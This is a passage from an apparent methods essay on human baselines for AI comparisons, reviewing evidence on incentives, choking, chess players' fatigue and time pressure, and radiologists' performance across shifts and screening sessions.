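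In a second experiment, 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did two four-minute tasks for up to $30 each and again for up to $300 each. When the stakes were higher, they alternated between two keys faster but were worse at finding the two numbers in a grid that added up to ten, even though they had practised the grid task beforehand. A third experiment varied the audience and kept the pay at 33 cents per anagram. The 39 students at the University of Chicago solved an average of 1.16 anagrams out of three when they worked privately and 0.67 when they stood up and worked in front of the group.

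These results call for some caution. In September 2026 the journal *Psychological Science* retracted a 2002 paper on deadlines that Ariely had written with Klaus Wertenbroch, after outside analysts found signs of tampering in its data. It was the second paper coauthored by Ariely to be retracted, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). Both retractions concern different experiments, and research assistants who didn't know the hypothesis ran the games in India. Even so, the finding is striking and the samples were small, so it should carry less weight until other teams have repeated it.

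### Why performance can rise and then fall

Psychologists call it *choking under pressure* when people who care more about the outcome perform worse. The oldest explanation is the Yerkes–Dodson law, named after two psychologists who in 1908 trained rodents to avoid the parts of a cage that gave electric shocks. The animals learned fastest when the shocks were moderate. The law generalises this into an upside-down U, in which performance improves with arousal up to a peak and then gets worse.

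Two opposing effects can explain the shape of the curve. More money makes people try harder, which helps a lot at first. Once they are trying as hard as they can, more money can't increase their effort, but it can still add worry. A larger reward therefore improves performance while people can still try harder and worsens it afterwards. The turning point comes sooner for people who were already keen.

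Researchers have proposed several ways the worry could hurt performance. A person may start to supervise movements that normally run automatically, like a golfer who thinks about each part of the swing. Strong motivation can also narrow attention, which is a problem when the solution depends on noticing an unusual connection. Thoughts about the money may also take up mental capacity that the task needs. None of these would hurt someone who only has to press two keys as fast as possible, and the MIT students did improve at that. But the explanations don't fit every result. Ariely and colleagues had expected performance on the two concentration games not to suffer, and they saw no clear difference between those games and the others.

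It is also unclear why the Nairobi students didn't choke, since they too could earn more than a month's income. One possible reason is that their questions rewarded slow thought, whereas many of the games in India required quick or precise movements. Choking is unlikely in most human baselines, because the bonuses are only a few dollars. It is more likely when experts face a machine in front of spectators or for a large poker prize.

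### What each kind of payment rewards

Two payment schemes with the same budget can encourage quite different behaviour. Suppose a participant has an answer that is 50% likely to be right, and another minute of checking would raise this to 70%. They could earn $12 an hour on some other task, so a minute of their time is worth 20 cents.

A flat fee for taking part gives test-takers no financial reason to check their answers. Checking costs them 20 cents and earns them nothing, so they profit most by submitting any answer the researchers will accept and then leaving. With a bonus of *b* for each correct answer, the extra minute earns 0.2 × *b* on average, which covers its cost only if *b* is at least $1. Many people will check for less, out of pride or interest, but a bonus of five cents is unlikely to persuade someone in a hurry. Pay per correct answer also encourages people to guess instead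 of leaving a question blank, and to skip hard questions if the test is timed.

A penalty for slowness makes thinking more expensive. If the researchers deduct 10 cents for every minute, checking an answer costs 30 cents in total, and the bonus has to reach $1.50 to make checking worthwhile. The penalty may be suitable when speed is part of the claim, but it lowers accuracy in a test meant to measure knowledge.

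Prizes for the top few give people who might just win a strong reason to check every answer, but give those who expect to finish in the middle almost none. If there are ten prizes, coming eleventh pays the same as coming last, so it can also make sense to gamble on unlikely answers. Such prizes are better for finding out what the best people can do than for measuring the average. A bonus for passing a fixed threshold, like the ones in India, similarly gives people no reason to keep trying once they have passed or if they have no hope of passing.

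In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers to test the effect of a prize. The workers looked at tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and decided whether figures that supposedly came from an AI system were correct. Everyone was paid £1.95, and half were told that the most accurate 10% would receive another £0.75. The prize did not improve accuracy.

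This is weak evidence against bonuses in general, since a one-in-ten chance of £0.75 is worth an average of 7.5 pence. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the prize may have been too small or seemed out of reach. They also suggest that the workers were already doing their best and found the task hard. The detection rates partly support this, since workers caught 82% of misspelled figures but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules.

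Another part of the same experiment suggests that not everyone was doing their best. Some workers had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and they marked fewer figures as wrong than the others did. If a few seconds of typing was enough to change their judgements, the prize probably didn't get them to try as hard as they could.

Flat fees remain common in this kind of research. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with help from AI. Of the 88 that described how they paid people, 41 mentioned only a base payment and 47 offered some kind of bonus. Most gave no reason for the amount they chose, so readers often can't tell whether the pay was meant to get people's best work, imitate a real job or just meet a minimum wage.

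### Making the same offer to a model

Researchers comparing people with AI could in principle offer both the same reward. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting the zeros in a grid and copying distorted text. One version of the instructions promised 50 cents per correct answer, and another said there would be no payment. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each version.

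The models averaged 68.6% with the promise of money and 68.1% without it. When the instructions also told them that they were human participants in an experiment, they averaged 68.6% either way. A model's score on a single task sometimes rose or fell a lot, but these changes looked like chance. So leaving out the promise of money does not put these models at a disadvantage on these tasks.

Belotti and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a model has no effort to adjust, because each question sets off a fixed computation. This is too simple for models that write out their reasoning before answering, since they can vary how long they reason. The experiment gave them little chance to do so, because it set adjustable models to high reasoning effort in every condition and marked an answer wrong if the reasoning and answer together exceeded 2,048 tokens (the short pieces of text that models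 process). A model that reasoned for longer in response to the promise would have run into this limit. A test with a generous limit would show more clearly whether promised rewards affect how long models reason.

The same experiment shows that cheating with AI models threatens human baselines. Participants who work at home can photograph a question, give it to a model and copy the answer. At a typical rate of 25 cents per correct answer, someone who did this for 20 questions would have made an average of $2.66 to $3.92 after paying for the model, depending on which one they used. By choosing the best model for each task, they could have reached 93.1% accuracy. These figures come from models available in the spring of 2026, and newer ones have made cheating easier.

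When participants copy answers from AI models, the human baseline partly compares the AI system with other models. If those models are better than people at the task, copying raises the "human" score and hides the AI system's lead. Paying per correct answer may encourage copying, so a researcher who raises the bonus to increase effort could get a higher score because participants copied more.

Belotti and colleagues suggest looking for participants who neither improve with practice nor tire, and checking whether people respond to a change in pay. Both checks would wrongly flag many honest participants. Hanzal's volunteers, for example, had a steady error rate, and the workers who checked emissions figures didn't respond to the prize. Supervising participants while they work is more reliable, but it costs more and may itself make people work harder, as in the price-search study.

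## Chess games scored move by move

Most of the people in these experiments were students or online workers doing an unfamiliar task for a modest sum. Professional chess players have practised one task for most of their lives, and they play for prize money, titles and a public rating. Tournament organisers often record every move and how long the player took over it. Chess programs are now so much stronger than people that researchers can use one to score each move in a long game.

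Chess federations measure strength by the *Elo rating*, calculated from a player's results. Beginners are rated below 1,000, and grandmasters, who hold the game's highest title, are usually rated above 2,500. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the share of points each will score when they play each other, with a win worth one point and a draw half a point. A player rated 200 higher should score about 76%. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, put Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, at 2,856 and the engine Stockfish 14 at 3,544. People and programs have separate rating lists, so the gap is only approximate, but at face value Carlsen would score about two points in a hundred games against Stockfish.

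### How an engine scores a move

A chess engine works through the possible moves from the current position, the replies to them, and so on, up to a set depth. It scores each position at the end of these lines on factors such as the remaining pieces and the safety of the kings. It then works backwards, assuming each side always chooses its best move, to give every move available now a value. Values are measured in pawns, so +1 means White's position is about as good as having one extra pawn, and −1 means the same for Black.

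*Engine-scored error* is how much value a player's move loses compared with the engine's best move. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) gives an example from a professional game. The engine valued the position at +0.95 if Black moved a knight to b4, with higher numbers being worse for Black. Black captured on b2 with the queen instead, and the value rose to +1.14. The error was 1.14 − 0.95 = 0.19 pawns, a slight mistake.

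A player's average error depends on skill as well as on tiredness or stress. If the players in the last round of a tournament make fewer errors than those in the first, that may be because weaker players have dropped out. Most studies therefore compare each player's own errors under different conditions, which removes any lasting difference in skill between players. They also usually leave out each player's first 15 moves, because professionals often play these from memory.

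Even when players are compared with themselves, the positions they face differ in difficulty. A player's error could grow or shrink between the twentieth move and the fortieth for that reason alone.

### Fatigue over a long game

Strittmatter and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing the players with an engine restricted to roughly the strength of a player rated 2,700. They had 106,391 moves from 1,982 games, played between 2014 and 2017 by professionals rated at least 2,500. An average game lasted 41 moves per player and a little over three hours. The restricted engine chose a move for every position, and a much stronger engine scored both its move and the player's. The restricted engine never tires, so if people do worse relative to it as the game goes on, harder positions are a less likely explanation.

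The human move was as good as the restricted engine's move in 60% of positions, better in 17.5% and worse in 22.3%. Strittmatter and colleagues then estimated how these chances changed with the number of moves the player had already made in the game. They held constant the time left on the clock, the time spent on the move, the complexity of the position and whether the player was ahead or behind.

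Each earlier move lowered the chance of a better-than-engine move by 0.17 percentage points. Over 40 moves, that adds up to 0.17 × 40 = 6.8 points, a large fall from an average of 17.5%. Scoring starts at move 16, so a game would have to reach move 56 for the full effect, and few games last that long. The average game ends at move 41, so the fall over its scored part is about 4 points.

Across all positions, the restricted engine beat the human move 4.8 points more often than it lost to it, so *G* = 4.8. The average scored move came about 17 moves after move 16, the first one scored. The human's net score fell by an estimated 0.17 points per move, so the average loss relative to move 16, *f*, is about 2.9 points. The corrected gap is *G* − *f* = 4.8 − 2.9 = 1.9 points. In a contest this close, fatigue would account for more than half of the engine's lead without reversing it, if the whole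 decline really is fatigue.

### Tired players or easier positions

Better-than-engine moves became rarer, but worse-than-engine moves did not become more common, so the player and the restricted engine must have tied more often. This doesn't look like fatigue, which should cause more mistakes. We'd expect more ties if the positions became easier, because both would then find the best move.

Many late positions are easy in this sense. Both sides may have so few pieces left that several moves lead safely to a draw, or they may be repeating moves because neither can make progress. To check whether such positions affected their results, Strittmatter and colleagues dropped every position that the engine valued at exactly 0.00, about a sixth of the total. They also repeated the analysis with Komodo, an engine with a different style of play, as the restricted opponent.

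| Change for each earlier move, in percentage points | Human move better than engine's | Human move worse than engine's |
|---|---|---|
| All positions | −0.18 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| All positions, allowing for time spent on the move | −0.17 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Without positions valued at 0.00 | −0.12 | +0.09 |
| Komodo as the restricted engine | −0.14 | 0.00 (not significant) |

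With the dead-level positions excluded, the pattern looks much more like fatigue. Over the scored part of an average game, good moves fall by about 3 points and bad moves rise by about 2. Including those positions had apparently obscured the rise in bad moves.

Another check gives less support to the fatigue explanation. When Strittmatter and colleagues counted hours of play instead of moves, each hour lowered the chance of a better move by 3.6 points and the chance of a worse move by 0.9 points. Tiredness is unlikely to make experts commit fewer mistakes, so easier positions probably still explain part of the trend. The adjustment for complexity may not remove this problem, because it uses the time an engine needs to analyse a position, and a position that a computer analyses quickly can still confuse a person. The restricted engine may also be stronger, relative to people, in some phases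 of the game than in others.

Players also influence how much tired play is recorded. More than half of these games were draws, and players can often agree to a draw. If a tired player in a level position does so, the game ends before fatigue can cause more mistakes, and the data will understate how much it could have hurt. Players can also rest a little while their opponent thinks. Participants in a human baseline usually have a fixed list of questions and neither of these opportunities, so the same amount of work could tire them more than it tires a chess player.

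### Fatigue and the clock

Players usually have less time left as the game goes on, so time pressure is easy to mistake for fatigue. We can distinguish them because some players are short of time at move 35, while others have plenty at move 45. This happens because some players use up their time much earlier than others, and the standard rules give players an extra 30 minutes after move 40.

Strittmatter and colleagues found that an extra hour on the clock raised the chance of a better-than-engine move by 3.9 percentage points and lowered the chance of a worse-than-engine move by 2.5. When they controlled for the time spent on the move, the effect on better moves nearly vanished and the drop in worse moves grew to 9.4 points. So having too little time mainly causes bad moves, whereas the main change later in a game is that players make fewer unusually good ones.

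Time limits affect even the best chess players. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, studied two years when the tournament at Wijk aan Zee, in the Netherlands, added a contest in blitz, a very fast form of the game. They compared 20 grandmasters' games at an average of three minutes per move with their blitz games against the same opponents, at about 7.5 seconds per move. In blitz, the share of moves with an error rose from 20% to 27%, and the average error grew from 0.98 to 1.45 pawns. Together, these increases nearly doubled the average loss per move, from 0.20 to 0.38 pawns. Eighteen of the 20 players did worse at blitz.

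Yet within slow games, quicker moves tend to be better. Sunde and colleagues found this in more than 80,000 professional moves, even after allowing for the difficulty of the position and the time left. Players probably move quickly when they recognise the right move and think longer when they are unsure, so the long thought itself doesn't cause the mistakes. The same pattern can appear in a human baseline. If participants' slowest answers are often wrong, a stricter time limit wouldn't necessarily help them, and the blitz results suggest that it would make their answers worse.

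### Playing from home

When the COVID-19 pandemic stopped ordinary tournaments, elite players began to compete from home for serious prize money. *Cognitive Performance in the Home Office* (Künn, Seel and Zegners, 2020) compared the games of eight such players in an online event in spring 2020 with games from the in-person World Rapid Championships of 2015 to 2019, where most of the eight had played. Both events gave each player 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move. The data covered 27,267 moves from 441 games.

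Players' errors were 16.8% larger online, though they were not significantly more likely to make one. A loss of this size would be a concern for the many human baselines that rely on people working at home. The players had webcams and officials watching them, so simple slacking is an unlikely explanation. Künn, Seel and Zegners suggest that people may miss the intense atmosphere of a hall full of others concentrating. Carlsen's team seems to have had a similar worry. According to ChessBase's *Online Chess and Working from Home* (2020), his assistant rented a holiday lodge for one tournament to get him out of "home office mode".

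The effect looks too large, however. Künn, Seel and Zegners calculated that it corresponds to a loss of 219 rating points, although they expected the true loss over a whole game to be smaller. A player who lost that much would score only about 22% against their former self. For comparison, Vidulich and Tsang recount that Garry Kasparov's performance dropped by 104 points when he played several masters or grandmasters at once, which would have taken him from first in the world to about sixtieth. It's hard to believe that playing from home hurts a player twice as much as facing several strong opponents simultaneously.

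Part of the problem may be how increases in error are converted into rating points. The conversion depends on how much a player's errors shrink as their own rating rises, and elite players' ratings don't vary much over five years. If that effect is underestimated, the same increase in error will translate into too many points.

The 16.8% figure depends heavily on statistical adjustments. With adjustments only for the player and the move number, errors were no larger online than in person. The difference appeared after adjustments for the complexity of the position, the time left, the players' ratings and the stage of the tournament. These adjustments are reasonable, but any flaw in them would directly affect the result.

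The two kinds of event also gave players different reasons to take risks. The online players met in short matches of four games, while the championships paired them with a new opponent in every round. A player who is losing a short match needs a win rather than a draw, and may choose a risky move that the engine marks as an error. With only eight players and one online event, we can't separate the effect of playing at home from the effect of that event. The study's 2022 journal version reported that the effect shrank over time, which suggests that unfamiliarity with serious online play was part of the cause.

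### Air, fasting and the time of day

Künn, Palacios and Pestel (2023), in *Indoor Air Quality and Strategic Decision Making*, placed sensors in the hall during three German tournaments between 2017 and 2019. They followed 121 players through 609 games and more than 30,000 moves. Each tournament had seven rounds over eight weeks, so the same person played in cleaner air on some days than on others. The place, weekday and time of day stayed the same. Players couldn't choose the air in the hall, and they may not have noticed when it got worse.

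The researchers measured fine particles, which come from sources such as car exhausts and are small enough to enter the bloodstream. When the concentration rose by 10 micrograms per cubic metre, the chance of a meaningful error rose by 2.1 percentage points, an increase of about a quarter, since such errors occurred on about 8% of moves. MIT News' *Chess players face a tough foe* reports that errors also became 10.8% larger, and 17.3% larger between moves 31 and 40, when players were hurrying to meet the time limit. Carbon dioxide and temperature made no detectable difference.

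The number of moves makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because everyone in the hall breathed much the same air and three tournaments of seven rounds provide only 21 rounds to compare. Anything else that differed between clean and dirty days could distort the estimate. To address this, Künn, Palacios and Pestel matched games from Germany's top league between 2003 and 2019 with outdoor pollution readings, and again found more errors on polluted days. They found a similar pattern when they used only the changes in pollution caused by shifts in the wind, which are unlikely to affect players in any other way.

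Most organisers of human baselines don't measure air quality, so a loss of about two points from this cause would usually go unnoticed.

During Ramadan, observant Muslims don't eat or drink between dawn and sunset, and many also lose sleep because they get up before dawn to eat. *The Ramadan Gambit* (Buckland and Smerdon, 2026) covers nearly 300,000 tournament games played over ten years by almost 10,000 expert players from 178 countries. It compares Muslim players' moves during Ramadan with the same players' moves at other times, while allowing for month-to-month changes that affected everyone.

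They found no effect on overall move quality or on the share of moves that were the best or nearly so. The estimates were close to zero and precise enough to rule out a substantial loss. Large errors increased by 0.13 percentage points, or about one extra per 770 moves, but this increase disappeared or changed under other reasonable analyses.

Some Muslim players will not have fasted, which would dilute any effect, but this probably doesn't explain the result. A survey indicated that many Muslim chess players do fast, and adjusting for non-fasters did not produce a robust loss. Buckland and Smerdon also found no sign that players avoided games during Ramadan or changed their behaviour to compensate. The study is the best evidence from chess that motivated experts can withstand considerable physical strain. It is less informative about a whole night without sleep, or about people who are not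 used to fasting.

In the air study, a modest amount of pollution seems to do more harm than a day without food or water, which is puzzling. Particles may affect the brain in a way that motivation can't overcome. The players also differed. Buckland and Smerdon studied experts, and in the air study weaker players suffered most when they were short of time. But the Ramadan study is far larger, and the simplest explanation may be that the pollution estimate is somewhat too high.

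Time of day seems to affect people's playing style more than their results. In *Time to decide* (2017), María Juliana Leone and colleagues analysed games from an online chess server and found that people moved more slowly and accurately in the morning, and faster and less accurately later in the day. Their results stayed about the same, presumably because the time they saved made up for the weaker moves. Saving time doesn't help on an untimed test, so people might score lower on one in the evening. Online players can also choose when to play and log off when they feel too tired, whereas test participants with an appointment can't.

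### Falling behind

Tournament records contain few indifferent players, so they can't show how much low effort worsens play. They are more useful for studying how players who already care a lot respond when they start losing.

Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta published the best-known study of this in 2016. They looked at matches in which two players meet an even number of times and alternate colors. White moves first and has an advantage. In the games that Strittmatter and colleagues studied, for example, White won 28% and Black won 16%. The advantage should cancel out over a match, because both players have White equally often and a random draw decides who has it first. Yet the player who started with White won about 60% of the matches that had a winner. González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta argue that this player is more likely to take an early lead, and that the stress of being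 behind then makes the opponent play worse.

The random draw makes this good evidence that the order matters, but it doesn't show what the players felt. There is also some reason for caution, because a larger study by Martin Kocher, Marc Lenz and Matthias Sutter in 2012 did not confirm a similar, earlier finding by Palacios-Huerta and Jose Apesteguia that the team that kicks first in a football penalty shoot-out wins about 60% of the time.

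Strittmatter and colleagues tested a related idea and found no significant difference between players with White and Black, or between favourites and underdogs, in how they responded to fatigue, time pressure and the state of the game. This was not a replication, because each pair of players met only once in the tournaments they studied, so nobody started a game already trailing that opponent.

A mistake can also upset a player mid-game. *Errors in Chess Impair Subsequent Performance of Novices, But Not Experts*, an analysis of more than a million online games, found that novices played worse after an error but experts did not. If the same is true of exams, one hard question early in a test could lower a novice baseline more than an expert one. Researchers could reduce this problem by randomizing the question order for each participant.

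Being behind may even help professionals. Strittmatter and colleagues found that players more than half a pawn behind were 3.1 percentage points more likely than players in level positions to beat the restricted engine's move, and 2.5 points less likely to do worse than it. Those more than half a pawn ahead were 7.9 points more likely to do worse. They may have relaxed, or deliberately chosen safe moves that gave up a little of their advantage, which can be a sensible way to beat a human.

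The benefit of being behind disappeared when Strittmatter and colleagues measured the size of errors instead of counting them. Players in worse positions then did slightly worse than players in level ones, probably because their occasional mistakes were bigger. The same pressure could therefore make people look better on a test that counts correct answers and worse on one that penalises serious mistakes more heavily.

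## Medical experts in studies and in real service

When a radiologist (a doctor who interprets medical images) overlooks a tumour, the patient may lose years of life. Comparisons of doctors with AI usually remove this danger by using a *reader study*, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of past cases with no effect on patients. The researchers already know which patients had the disease, so they can mark every answer, and they can give an algorithm the same images.

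Reader studies contain a higher share of diseased cases than routine screening does. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, report that English breast screening finds 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a study would need more than 6,000 ordinary cases to include 50 cancers, so researchers add diseased cases. For example, Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008), in *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, used mammograms (breast X-rays) from 30 women with cancer and 170 without, which made cancer almost twenty times as common as in the English programme.

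Readers in a study may also lack some of their usual help, such as a patient's earlier scans or the option of ordering another test. Researchers usually decide how many cases people read in one sitting, whereas staff in a real service can often choose when to take a break.

These differences push scores in different directions. People may try less hard when no patient is at risk. But they also know that someone is marking their answers, and a set with many diseased cases may make them more alert.

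### Before and after a day's work

Participants in reader studies often rate how suspicious each case looks instead of answering yes or no. Researchers can then calculate the hit rate and false-alarm rate at every decision threshold, from lenient to strict, and plot one against the other. The *area under the curve*, or AUC, is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen diseased case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

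In *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy* (2010), Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues asked 40 radiologists and trainees to look for fractures in 60 bone examinations, half of which contained one. Everyone read the set once before any clinical work and once after a full day's work. The average AUC fell from 0.885 before work to 0.852 after, which means the chance of rating a healthy case as more suspicious than a fractured one rose from about 12% to 15%. An algorithm with an AUC of 0.87 would have scored below these readers before work but above them after it.

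*Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that fatigue reduced trainees' performance more than that of qualified radiologists. Krupinski, Berbaum and Caldwell found the same difference when they tested 44 people on small growths in lung scans (*Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?*). *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) reports that the trainees' accuracy fell from 79% to 75% after a day's work, while the qualified radiologists showed no such drop. In a third experiment from the same research group, 20 radiologists who had worked for eight hours detected major fractures as well as 20 others who were not tired. A baseline of trainees therefore probably needs a larger correction for fatigue than one of specialists.

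Working through the night seems to do more harm. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (Aquino, Shah and Kaplan, 2025) describes an experiment in which radiologists read 20 bone X-rays at the end of a nine-hour day shift and again at the end of a nine-hour night shift. After the night shift they took 36 seconds per case instead of 25, yet were less accurate. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that the accuracy score fell from 0.926 after the day shift to 0.806 after the night shift. This drop is more than three times the one in the first fracture study, but its size is very uncertain because only 12 people took part and five of the X-rays were normal.

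The order of the cases can also change scores within a reader study. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* reports that everyone in the first fracture study saw 30 easier cases and then 30 harder ones. A fall in accuracy during the session could therefore come from the harder cases, although this doesn't affect the comparison between morning and evening. Practice can instead raise scores during a test. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI (abMRI) interpretation training for mammogram readers*, mammogram readers interpreted a shortened type of breast MRI scan, and those new to MRI improved during the test while experienced readers didn't.

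Here too, feeling tired was a poor guide to accuracy. In *Take a break*, mammography readers assessed 40 three-dimensional breast scans with or without breaks. Those without breaks reported more fatigue and had longer blinks, but they were no less accurate.

All these experiments asked people to do extra reading for research. Someone who has just finished a long shift may not try as hard for a researcher as for a patient, so part of the measured loss could come from weaker effort. Records from real services avoid this problem.

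### A million women in English screening

In England, two experts, called readers, examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. *Sensitivity*, or the hit rate, is the share of women with cancer whom a reader recalls. *Specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not recall.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the records of 1,069,566 women and 360 experts. They counted how many women each expert had assessed since the last break, defined as at least 20 minutes without entering a decision. To measure misses, they included cancers found through symptoms within three years of screening.

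Sensitivity showed no statistically significant change over as many as 200 consecutive cases, but the recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.69% at the hundredth case and 3.24% at the two-hundredth. The average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. Since most recalled women don't have cancer, the lower recall rate meant fewer false alarms and higher overall accuracy. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the first and last recall rates would be 28,400 recalls a year.

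Breaks partly undid this change. Experts who had not read for at least eight hours began with a recall rate of about 5%, compared with 4.7% when experts returning from shorter breaks were included. A human baseline based only on people's first few cases of the day would therefore measure their performance when they raise the most false alarms.

Differences between the women whose mammograms were read early and late in a session do not seem to explain the fall in recalls. If women with more suspicious mammograms happened to have earlier appointments, experts reading in appointment order would recall fewer women as the session went on, even if they behaved the same way throughout. But in half of the batches in the trial that supplied the data, software showed the cases to one expert in appointment order and to the other in reverse. If the women had caused the trend, recalls should have fallen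 for the first expert and risen for the second, but they fell for both. This check covered only the first 60 or so positions, but much of the decline occurred there.

The trial mainly tested whether reversing the order for one of the two experts would catch more cancers. If both experts are at their worst on the same women, a tumour near the end of the batch gets two poor readings. Reversing one expert's order should give every woman at least one fresh reader. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that the reversal made no detectable difference to cancer detection, so any decline within these short batches, typically of about 35 women, must have been small.

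The evidence for longer sessions is less precise. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues estimated that every five extra cases multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998 (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 190 cases, or 38 steps of five, this compounds to 0.998³⁸ ≈ 0.93, a 7% fall in the odds, with an interval from a fall of about 20% to a rise of 3%. A moderate loss over a very long session therefore remains possible, even with a million women in the data.

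The experts also chose when to stop, so the records for the two-hundredth case come only from people who felt able to continue. Chess records have a similar gap, because tired players can agree to a draw and avoid further moves. These results are a good guide to self-paced screening, but they may understate the fatigue of people who have to finish a fixed set of cases.

### The same trade-off in Norway

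*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) examined 2,937,312 readings by 148 Norwegian radiologists. Its model adjusted for time of day, weekday and differences between radiologists. Sensitivity fell and specificity rose as a batch went on. The last two columns below come from applying the usual signal-detection formulas to the study's estimates.

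| Position in batch | Sensitivity | Specificity | Discrimination (*d*′) | Decision threshold (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 94.8% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 86.9% | 95.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 84.8% | 96.2% | 2.80 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 82.4% | 96.8% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

The radiologists' ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue hardly changed. They missed more cancers mainly because they wanted stronger evidence before flagging a case.

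This means that comparing sensitivity alone can make an AI look better or worse than the radiologists, depending on when the researchers sampled the human readings. Suppose an algorithm had a sensitivity of 86.9% and a specificity of 95.5%, the same as the radiologists at their hundredth case. It would miss more cancers than they did at their tenth case and fewer than they did at their two-hundredth, although its discrimination was about the same as theirs throughout.

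Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think a stricter threshold could explain the results in both countries. If English experts began by recalling women with very faint signs of cancer, becoming stricter would mostly spare healthy women. The same shift would lead to more missed cancers in Norway if radiologists there were already passing over the faintest signs. This is possible, but Norwegian radiologists flagged an even larger share of women at the start of a batch than English experts did. Chance may be a simpler explanation for the difference. Cancers detected in Norway fell from 4.0 per 1,000 readings at position 10 to 3.6 at position 200. This 10% drop is well within the range consistent with the English data.

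The Norwegian figures also leave out some missed cancers, because Backmann and colleagues had no data on *interval cancers*, which are found between screenings. They could count a cancer as missed by one radiologist only if the other had flagged it, so they counted a tumour that both overlooked as a healthy case.

Suppose two radiologists each find 80 out of 100 cancers, independently of one another. The second finds 16 of the 20 that the first missed, and the four that both missed are missing from the data. The first radiologist's sensitivity therefore appears to be 80/96, or 83%. If both later find only 70 out of 100, nine cancers are missing from the data and the apparent sensitivity is 70/91, or 77%. A real fall of ten points looks like a fall of about six. Faint tumours are hard for everyone to find, so in practice both radiologists would miss even more of the same cancers.

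Including every interval cancer creates the opposite problem, because some of these tumours weren't visible at the time of screening. Backmann and colleagues cite reviews in which radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms and judged that about a quarter of interval cancers had been missed. The English method therefore probably understates experts' sensitivity, while the Norwegian one overstates it.

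The Norwegian study also had no reversed reading order to rule out differences between the women whose images were read early and late in a batch. Radiologists found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings in the first three positions and 3.8 after position 66. Backmann and colleagues suspect that radiologists sometimes heard about suspicious cases from coworkers and read those first. The researchers left the first three positions out of their model, but similar sorting further down the batch could still have affected the trend.

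### Missing what is rare

People are more likely to miss something when they seldom see it. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*, and Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe it as well established for radiologists. A radiologist who expects nearly every image to be normal may stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before reporting a tumour. Rest won't prevent this, because it can happen on the first case after a good night's sleep.

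It may cause some of the changes during a session, just as laboratory watchers seem to become stricter once they learn how rare signals are. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest this could explain why experts became faster and recalled fewer women while their discrimination stayed about the same.

The prevalence effect is a serious problem for reader studies that compare people with AI, because diseased cases are much more common in these studies than in service. People will probably catch a larger share of those cases than they would in service, and raise more false alarms. An algorithm with a fixed threshold gives the same result for an image however rare the disease is. If it beats radiologists on sensitivity in a reader study, its advantage might be larger in real screening, but any advantage in specificity might shrink or disappear. Correcting the human baseline for fatigue and effort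 would not remove the prevalence effect.

### Errors on night shifts

Hospitals often track radiology errors by counting *discrepancies*, cases where a second radiologist disagrees with the first report. These records suggest that long shifts increase errors somewhat. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe a study of 8,062 images read by ten trainees on shifts of more than ten hours. Major discrepancies occurred in 2% of reports from the last two hours and 1% of earlier ones. In a study of 2.9 million examinations, longer shifts and heavier workloads were also associated with more major discrepancies.

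The difference between day and night is usually smaller. Aquino and colleagues cite major discrepancy rates of 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight for X-rays, ultrasound and CT scans, or one extra per 10,000 examinations. For MRI scans and CT scans of blood vessels, the rate rose from 0.15% by day to 0.23% overnight, which is still only eight extra per 10,000. If a model made noticeably fewer errors than daytime radiologists on the same cases, the time of day would not explain its lead.

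Some hospitals find no increase at night. In one analysis that Aquino and colleagues describe, the number of pediatric radiologists' reports with something to learn from was lowest between 10 pm and 7 am and highest between 5 pm and 10 pm. The overnight shift had the lowest number even though it had the highest average volume of work. Some hospitals have dedicated night teams, and people who cope well with nights may be more likely to join and stay in them.

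*Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 8,338 emergency reports by 14 junior radiologists in Shanghai. Senior colleagues corrected 25.1% of the reports from day shifts and 21.9% of those from night shifts, but the difference was not statistically significant. The correction rate fell over the course of a shift, from 28.9% to 22.2% by day and from 22.9% to 19.0% at night.

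The junior doctors had at least 24 hours of rest before a night shift, and their workload dropped from about 30 reports an hour to 10 after 2 am, so they may really have made fewer mistakes. But the senior radiologists checked the reports during their own shifts and, if they were tired too, may have overlooked errors they would have caught earlier.

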